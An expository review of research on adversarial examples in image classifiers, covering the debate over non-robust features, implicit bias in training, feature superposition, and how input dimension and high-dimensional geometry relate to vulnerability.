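The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. The disagreement was therefore about how to interpret the experiment.

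Perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. If an attack makes a dog very slightly more cat-shaped, and the labels are otherwise random, that trace is the best visible clue to the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier only on features that are provably robust. With the random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from such traces. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. In that version, the visible features point to the wrong class and a small perturbation can't reverse them, so such traces don't explain the 43.7%.

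Nakkiran's objection goes further. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an attack that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still recognise the true class. At each step it moves towards the target class for the first network and towards the true class for the other ten. This should remove any pattern that the networks have in common. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

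| Attack | Fools the network it was made for | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns for another network to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights, and distinguishes them from adversarial examples that add or remove features of the data.

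Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tolerate changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. As in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noisy half-images, fitting the bad examples forced the decision boundary close to the good ones.

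In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept these results and say they never meant to claim that features are the only cause. They argue that fixing a network's errors won't remove adversarial examples as long as the network also relies on useful but fragile patterns. They add that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since the examples from which a new network learns nothing also fail to fool it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from errors and how much from fragile patterns. Nakkiran says that PGD finds features, but a defence that removed them might leave bugs that another attack could find.

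The definition of a non-robust feature is a weaker point because, as Goh shows, it also covers a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. The chessboard classifier for the half-images relies on such a mixture. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because nearly any robust feature can be made non-robust this way. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but reply that the relabelling experiment doesn't. They argue that an attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the results would learn nothing that helped with real images. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition. Nobody in the exchange offered a definition that separates these mixtures from features that are themselves both fragile and useful.

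The faint patterns may also be more closely related to what people see than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that respond to artefacts in a dataset from those that respond to small patterns entangled with visible ones. A patch of fur texture, for example, might look meaningless on its own but occur wherever there is a cat. If many non-robust features are of this second kind, what networks use is not cleanly separate from what people see.

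### Useful for which task?

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only for networks that learn from class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They used three methods that need no labels: matching two altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. For each method, they trained networks on images containing either mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then measured how well a linear classifier could sort images using what each network had learned. They divided each score by the same method's score on natural images.

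Each of the three methods, and ordinary training with labels, received a relative score. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest scores were 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the designs were the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

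The result limits the claim about transfer, but I-do-not-need-labels methods may be an unfair test of whether the patterns are real.

The non-robust images still look like the unrelated originals. Training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern instead of the visible scene, so the network could score badly even if the pattern predicts the label well. Li and colleagues tested the images with matched internal features, not the relabelled ones, so their results don't undermine the 43.7% figure.

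Li and colleagues' other finding is a more serious objection. They repeated the 2019 experiment in which ordinary training on "robust" images gave a robust network, but tested with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Networks trained with labels kept only limited accuracy, and the worst of the four training methods kept about 0.2%. Filtering the data therefore removed much less of the vulnerability than the 2019 results suggested, and Li and colleagues infer that the data aren't its only source.

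### What training adds

Networks have some sensitivity to input changes even before training. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with random weights, the usual starting point for training. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. For sufficiently wide networks without constant terms, and with changes measured in L-infinity, the paper proves that this constant grows in proportion to the number of inputs and only very slowly with depth. Training changes the weights, so the result doesn't establish how sensitive the trained network will be.

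*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) until they fit every example, when the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. Such training tends towards solutions that satisfy the conditions for a maximum margin, measured in the network's weights. With m examples of length √d, an L2 change on the order of √(d/m) is enough to flip any such solution's classifications of them, whereas a robust network could withstand changes on the order of √d.

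In 2023, Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* to clustered data with nearly perpendicular cluster centres. The trained network classifies new examples well, even with far more hidden units than it needs, but is still fragile. The same tendency of gradient flow produces both the accuracy and the fragility.

A small calculation with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions shows how this can happen. Half the clusters are positive and half are negative, and their centres are perpendicular vectors of length 100. The centres are 141.4 apart, so no classifier can withstand an L2 change of more than 70.7 at every centre. All four networks below classify every centre correctly.

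| Hidden layer | Smallest L2 change that brings a centre to the boundary |
|---|---|
| One ReLU for the sum of the positive centres, one for the sum of the negative centres | 10 |
| One ReLU per cluster | 14 |
| One ReLU per cluster, silent until the input is halfway to that centre's usual response | 50 |
| One ReLU per cluster, with its output cubed | 70.7 |

The first network uses the clusters much as the averaging rule uses weak features, and an attacker can move the input slightly along all 100 centres at once. Giving each cluster its own unit hardly helps, because 50 wrong-class units, each responding at about 2% of its usual strength, together outweigh the one correct unit. A threshold removes those weak responses, and cubing makes them negligible.

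Gradient descent tends to find networks that average features together. The 2024 paper *Feature Averaging* proves this for data in clusters with perpendicular centres. Each hidden unit learns an average of several centres, although the network would be more robust if each centre had its own unit.

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with a version that raises its output to a higher power, as in the last row of the table. Their analysis of training indicates that each hidden unit then lines up with one cluster of the data, and that the trained network is robust as well as accurate. The data and training method are the same as in the fragile case, so for these data the choice of hidden unit determines whether the network is robust. Schmidt's rounding step had a similar effect on features that are always +1 or −1.

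These results apply to networks with one hidden layer and clusters that hardly overlap in direction, a setting very different from deep networks trained on photographs. They also don't contradict Tsipras's bound, because in his model no robust classifier is as accurate as the fragile one, while in the cluster models such a classifier exists but training doesn't find it. Nobody has shown which model is closer to real images. In the cluster models, the training labels also affect what the network learns. *Feature Averaging* proves that if the labels identify the individual cluster instead of the positive or negative class, an ordinary ReLU network learns the clusters separately, and one can build a classifier from it that is as robust as the data allow.

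## Overlapping features inside networks

A network can give every cluster its own hidden unit only if it has enough units. Networks trained on photographs or text probably need to represent far more features than they have units, so features have to share units. Since 2022, several researchers have argued that attackers exploit this sharing.

### Features as directions

In this debate, a feature is something that a layer of the network represents, such as "contains fur" or "is written in French", and not a pixel or a word count. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each such feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the activations are roughly

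h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". The paper adds that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

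The next layer can read off feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. If all the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the result is exactly aⱼ. But a layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. A network that stores more features than that (superposition) has to let some of them overlap, and the readout becomes

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

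The second term, interference, can stay small because a space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. For example, random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.05. With overlaps of that size, the interference depends mostly on how many other features are active and whether their effects add together or cancel.

| Other features active | Added to the readout of feature j |
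|---|---|
| Three at strength 1 | at most 0.15 |
| 100 at strength 0.2, overlaps of random sign | typically about 0.1 |
| 100 at strength 0.2, all with positive overlap | 1.0 |

The first row is an ordinary input, and a unit that ignores anything below 0.2 would remove its interference. The last row is an attack, and it adds as much as the real feature would at full strength, although no single feature has changed much.

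Linearity and independence both return here in a new form. The readout is a weighted sum, and it works only while few overlapping features are active together. This second condition resembles independence, but it differs because training takes account of correlations between features. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together got opposite ones. Training therefore puts the overlaps where they are harmless on ordinary data. An attacker can produce combinations that ordinary data don't contain, much as a spammer adds innocent words to spam, so the assumption that fails is closer to stationarity, the assumption that new inputs follow the same distribution as the training data.

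The scheme also needs some nonlinearity. Suppose two features with strengths a₁ and a₂ share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = a₁ − a₂. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature whenever the second is absent, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second whenever the first is absent. If both are present at strength 1, h is zero and both seem to be missing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reports that as the features become rarer, the fraction of variance the ReLU readout leaves unexplained goes to zero, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

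### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list, h = Wx, and reconstruct the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was zero. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% zeros it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

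The matrix WᵀW shows how an attacker can use the overlaps. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects its own reconstruction. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, so an attacker can change the first output by altering other inputs. Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks to change the input by an L2 distance of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times its original level and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

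A short calculation suggests why vulnerability followed the number of features per dimension. Ignoring the ReLU, the best L2 attack on a feature shifts its readout by the budget times the length of its row. If 100 directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared length of each row is 100/20 = 5, the number of features per dimension. An attack with a given budget then causes five times the squared error that it would without superposition. The feature itself contributes only 1 of the 5, so an attacker who leaves it alone can still shift its readout by √4 = 2 per unit of budget, twice as much as by changing the feature directly.

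At lower levels of superposition, attacking through interference can be harder than changing the real feature directly. In the example, raising 100 features by 0.2 each is a change with an L2 length of 2, whereas raising the real feature by 1.0 has a length of only 1. Spreading the change helps the attacker there only if the limit applies to each feature separately, as an L-infinity limit does, or if changing the real feature would change the true class.

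Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from always to a tenth of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and generally to more vulnerability. This comparison is confounded, because changing how rare the features are also changes the inputs being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks trained on rarer features look less vulnerable, because inputs with fewer active features leave more ReLUs switched off, which gives an attacker fewer active units to exploit.

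They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained on equally sparse data. In the pair they compared in detail, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Two of Gorton and Lewis's results show that vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the robust networks were often harder to fool than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of the same number of features are safer than others. Opposite pairs may be safe because an opposite feature can cancel the one being read but can't falsely activate it.

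Elimadi asked in August 2026 why adversarial training reduces superposition. The proposed answer is that the network abandons non-robust features and so has fewer features to store. The experiment with planted weak features fits this answer, though only as an illustration. Elimadi also ran the experiment with 100 features of equal strength, and the adversarially trained network again dropped more features than the ordinary one. No feature was designed to be weaker or more fragile than the others, so the network can't have been dropping features because they were non-robust to begin with. Overlap alone may make some features not worth keeping under attack.

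Elimadi reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than those the network kept, which would support that reading. However, a dropped feature has a direction vector of almost zero length, and rescaling it to length 1 may produce little more than noise. The experiments also cover only a middle range, in which each feature is zero 78% to 90% of the time. At 98% and above, both kinds of network stored every feature.

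### A classifier with a known right answer

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial task in which the network classifies a list of numbers instead of reconstructing it. Each number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must compress the evidence for k classes into a layer of m dimensions before computing the k scores. After any attack, the researchers can add up the evidence again to check that the correct class hasn't changed, whereas with photographs a person has to judge this.

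When a network stores three classes in two dimensions, evidence for one class can change the scores of the others. Suppose the classes have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and the network reads each class along the same direction in which it stores the evidence. An input with evidence of 0.5, 0.6 and 0 gets scores of 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, so the network correctly picks class 2. If the evidence for class 3 rises from 0 to 0.1, the scores become 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03. The network now picks class 1, even though class 2 still has the most evidence, because the extra evidence for class 3 raised the score of class 1 and lowered that of class 2.

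If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the same change would raise the first two scores equally. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that the attack depends on the directions as well as the number of dimensions.

They derive the strongest L2 attack from class j to class k:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attack changes each input value in proportion to how much its direction lines up with the difference between wⱼ and wₖ. PGD, run without this formula, produced perturbations that had a cosine similarity to the predicted ones of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about zero.

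This agreement shows that one can calculate the attack from the overlaps, but not that the overlaps cause the vulnerability. The network is linear, so the formula is the L2 case of the dual-norm rule, applied to the product of two weight matrices. PGD should find the direction the formula gives in any linear network, whether or not its features overlap. Showing that overlaps cause the vulnerability requires comparing networks with more and less overlap.

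Stevinson and colleagues made that comparison and found no successful adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when there were as many dimensions as classes. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions.

| Hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
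| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The 92.0% shows that some errors remained even without compression. But the values fall sharply along each row, where the number of dimensions is fixed, so a smaller hidden layer can't be the reason. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

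### Transfer from shared arrangements

The same task may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that they transfer because networks resemble a common linear classifier. Stevinson and colleagues propose instead that networks trained on similar data arrange their overlapping features in similar ways. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

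To test this, they varied the correlations in the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, the rate was 33%. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98% of attacks transferred.

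The result with independent inputs is the most useful, because those networks learned the same task from the same kind of data and still shared few weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Learning the same task therefore isn't enough for attacks to transfer between networks, at least when the network has to compress its inputs and the data don't determine how.

Real photographs may constrain the arrangement less than the ring did. Image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps between classes, such as cats being closer to dogs. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the shared arrangement reflects which classes a network tends to confuse. If so, this account of transfer should work less well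 for very accurate networks.

### Image classifiers

Overlaps are easy to look for in a classifier's final layer, because its weights give the direction for each class. ResNet-18, a common image network, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers, so those directions can't all be perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final one in vision transformers, which are also widely used image networks, and varied its width.

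They then measured how each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changes a prediction from "truck" to "car" may also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". They compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

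Part of that pattern follows from the design. With a two-dimensional layer, two numbers determine all ten scores, so almost any shift that favours "car" over "truck" will have roughly the predicted side effects. A high correlation in a narrow layer is therefore weak evidence about what made the attack possible.

Robust accuracy is a more direct test, and it hardly changed. Under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the CIFAR-10 networks gave these results:

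| Dimensions | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Robust accuracy stayed flat, while accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with ordinary accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably infer that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of reduced capacity. But the figures are also evidence against superposition in the final layer as the main cause. The average overlap between classes fell from about 0.61 to 0.12 as that layer widened, and the networks became no harder to fool. The overlaps seem to have affected the form of the attacks but not whether they succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment didn't measure it.

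The effect also occurs without an added narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with a 384-dimensional representation and increasing weight decay, a common form of regularisation. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary regularisation can therefore crowd features into fewer dimensions, although the same caution applies to interpreting the correlation.

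### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Features in earlier layers have no labels, so researchers must estimate the features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, including some adversarially trained with various perturbation budgets. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

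They infer that robust networks have less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for why the error would fall. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations simpler, for example by concentrating their variation in fewer directions. An autoencoder could then reconstruct them more easily even if the features overlapped just as much.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the features active on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 features and images altered by PGD activated 351. Interference should produce such an increase, but FGSM, which also fools ordinary networks, raised the count only to 128. An autoencoder may also spread an activation over many features because the activation is unlike those it was trained on.

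Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used another measure and got a more complicated answer. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the autoencoder's total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount is known, the correlation between the measured and true amounts was 0.94.

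Adversarial training sometimes raised the effective number of features, which it should never do if robustness requires less superposition. In small networks, the number as much as doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Wider networks gained more features. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't.

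That conclusion may be compatible with the ImageNet result, since sorting photographs into 1,000 classes leaves a ResNet18 much less spare capacity than sorting them into ten. It rules out the simple prediction that robust networks always have less superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition is harmless. The measure counts features without recording how their directions overlap, so a robust network might store more features in a safer arrangement. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability.

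Neither measure is very reliable. Bereska and colleagues warn that a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, and that their figures are better for comparing networks than for counting features. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

### A primary cause or one of several

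Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, and say it isn't necessary. Earlier results support the weaker claim. FGSM raised the error of the logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s to 99%, even though that model had no hidden layer in which features could share space. Superposition could still be the main cause in deep networks, but showing that would require reducing it in a trained network without changing anything else and testing whether the network became harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to do this.

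They argue instead that superposition can explain six known facts about adversarial examples. Some of the explanations are natural. For example, perturbations would look like noise because they activate many unrelated features, and robust networks would be less accurate because they can store less. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out several of these connections, but they hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it.

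Interference between features is a harder explanation to apply to the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to recognise real cats from perturbations. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful internal computations. But a feature that merely overlaps with "cat" inside one network needn't occur in photographs of cats, so a second network should learn about cats from it only if both networks arrange their features alike. Nobody has tested whether they do in this experiment. Interference seems to explain Nakkiran's perturbations better, because they fooled the network they were made for but a new network learned nothing from them.

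### The same sum in a different place

The interference term has the same form as the sum in the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues add up tiny changes to thousands of pixels, each multiplied by a weight, while the interference term adds up small changes to many features inside the network, each multiplied by an overlap. In both cases random changes mostly cancel, and an attacker succeeds by matching the sign of each change to that of its weight or overlap. The size of the interference term depends on how many features share the space, and not directly on the number of pixels. Interference can also recur in later layers, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

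Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as refining the linear explanation. Linearity lets an attacker follow the gradient, and the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive. This makes superposition a possible source of the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described. Without superposition, the weights that read feature j point exactly along it. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the weights point about 63° away from it, and most of the network's sensitivity is to things unrelated to feature j. Tanay and Griffin attributed such a tilt to overfitting, but Elhage and colleagues note that a tilt caused by superposition could remain even with unlimited data, because sharing dimensions is the best the network can do with the space it has.

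The two accounts also make different predictions about a linear network with room for every feature. If linearity causes the vulnerability, such a network should still be easy to fool, given enough inputs. The uncompressed network in the artificial task was exactly linear, and all 1,000 attacks on it failed. But it had far fewer inputs than a photograph has pixels, so the result doesn't show whether the number of inputs matters.

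## Does input dimension make classifiers easier to attack?

The linear explanation predicts that a classifier becomes easier to fool as its number of inputs n grows, because an attacker can add up more tiny changes. Tanay and Griffin reply that the ordinary score w·x is also a sum over n inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, the score and the amount an attacker can shift it grow in proportion.

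Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They interpolated between the original pixels, added slight noise to every pixel at both sizes, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. However, a change that looks equally strong has a greater L2 length in a larger image, because the length adds up over all the pixels. The root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same at both sizes, 0.164 at the small size and 0.155 at the large one.

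### Repeated evidence and thinly spread evidence

Interpolation adds pixels but hardly any information about the digit, so this test favours Tanay and Griffin's view. A simple calculation shows when their view is right and when Goodfellow and colleagues' view is.

Suppose a classifier labels an example by the sign of the sum of its n inputs, and each input averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The sum is typically nμ or −nμ. An attacker who moves every input by ε toward the other class shifts the sum by nε, so reaching the boundary from a typical sum takes ε = μ, whatever n is. The number of inputs therefore matters only if μ changes with it.

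With 100 independent inputs and μ = 0.3, the classifier is 99.87% accurate. The table shows how much an attacker must change each input as n grows in two different ways, both of which leave the accuracy unchanged.

| Number of inputs | Copies of the same 100 inputs | The same total evidence spread over independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

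Tanay and Griffin say that copies of existing inputs add equally to the score and to the attack. In the last column, accuracy depends on μ√n, so μ must shrink as 1/√n to keep accuracy constant, and the change the attacker needs shrinks with it. The case with 10,000 inputs is the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues. If the new inputs are independent and each is as informative as the old ones, the attacker still needs a change of 0.3, and the classifier becomes almost perfectly accurate.

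The classifier is linear in every case, so how easy it is to attack depends on the data as well as on linearity and the number of inputs. The L2 distance to the boundary grows from 3 to 300 when the inputs are copies but stays at 3 when the evidence is thinly spread. Photographs probably fall in between, since neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other but a sharper picture also contains new detail.

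### Sensitivity from the starting weights

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that the classifier is at fault, because higher resolution should make images easier to classify. They also correct the 2014 formula, in which the attacker's shift is εmn for n inputs with mean absolute weight m. Engineers usually initialize networks with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals from growing or dying out across layers. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√n, so the shift grows as √n instead of n.

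Their theorem extends this from one unit to nearly any feedforward ReLU network. At the start of training, the L2 norm of each score's gradient doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, while the L1 norm, which determines the damage from a small L-infinity attack, grows as √n. Both results hold whatever the network's depth and layout. The proof assumes that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights, and that the weights average zero, have the usual variance and are uncorrelated. The usual starting weights at least approximately satisfy these conditions, but trained weights don't. The theorem also doesn't cover residual networks, in which layers add their input to their output.

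The constant-ratio objection does not apply to an untrained network, because its weights are unrelated to the image. The terms of w·x mostly cancel, so the score stays about the same size as input dimension grows, while the attacker's shift gets larger. Training aligns the weights with the images, which could make the score grow too, so trained networks need a separate test.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theorem predicts a gradient norm 8 times as large. After ordinary training, the norm still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, and the larger images were easier to attack, although accuracy was the same at every size. Adversarial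 training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that strength.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, found the same pattern when they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of copies. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool. But the paper also proves that this enlargement doesn't change how robust the best possible classifier is, provided the L2 budget grows in proportion to the side of the image. A classifier can average each block first, which restores the small image and brings the attacker's change back within the original budget. Adversarially trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts, with the L2 change needed to fool them doubling each time the side of the image doubled.

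Extra copies of pixels did not harm a linear support vector machine but did harm ordinarily trained networks, even though a robust solution was available. The random starting weights may explain the difference. In a first layer that connects every unit to every pixel, plain gradient descent changes each unit's weights only by adding multiples of the training images. A pattern that raises one pixel and lowers its copy by the same amount is perpendicular to all of those images, so training leaves the random weights along that pattern unchanged, and an attacker can use them. A support vector machine penalises the length of its weight vector, which removes such weights.

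This would be a form of boundary tilting caused by the starting point rather than by overfitting. It applies only loosely to convolutional networks, and neither group tested it directly. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients shrank on training images and grew on test images during training, and that the gap widened as √n. They suggest that networks may return to their initial gradient properties away from the training data.

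They also compared image sizes using about 80,000 real photographs, both at their full 256 pixels a side and shrunk. Vulnerability again rose with size. But adversarially trained networks achieved a much better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so extra pixels can help a network trained to resist attacks.

### Arguments from geometry

Other arguments rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional spaces to have nearly all their volume close to any sufficiently large region. These arguments don't assume that the classifier is linear or even that it has a gradient.

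In an early example from 2018, Gilmer and colleagues used two concentric spheres as the classes. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) reports that state-of-the-art networks had adversarial examples at most points even on this simple task, but notes that the result applies only to specific classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, instead describes the spheres example as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. For small changes, the result must be limited to specific classifiers, because a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre, with its boundary halfway between the spheres, withstands any L2 change smaller than half the gap.

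A classifier that makes a few mistakes is more vulnerable. Suppose it misclassifies 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The attack is hardest when all the errors form one round cap, because any other shape of the same size lies closer to the remaining points. Even then, a typical point is only about 0.023 from the cap. Mahloujifar and colleagues generalized this result to any imperfect classifier, provided the data are spread out enough for concentration to apply.

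Shafahi and colleagues drop the requirement that the classifier make mistakes. Their argument on the sphere has three steps:

1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The other classes then cover at least half.
2. Extend that other half by a distance ε in every direction. Whatever its shape, the extended region is at least as large as a half-sphere extended by the same distance. In three dimensions, a half-sphere extended by 0.05 covers about 52% of the sphere. In 10,000 dimensions, it covers all but about three ten-millionths.
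3. Only points outside the extended region are safe from attack. If the chosen class isn't crowded into that tiny remainder, nearly all of its members are either misclassified already or within ε of another class.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 occupy a cube instead. For a class to which the classifier gives at most half of the cube, the share of images that are misclassified or within L2 distance ε of another class is at least

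1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the cube. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the published statement has a misprint in the exponent, and this is the corrected form.) If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of its images are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of another class, whatever n is. For an image with 150,528 inputs, a distance of 1 means an average change of 0.0026 per input, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

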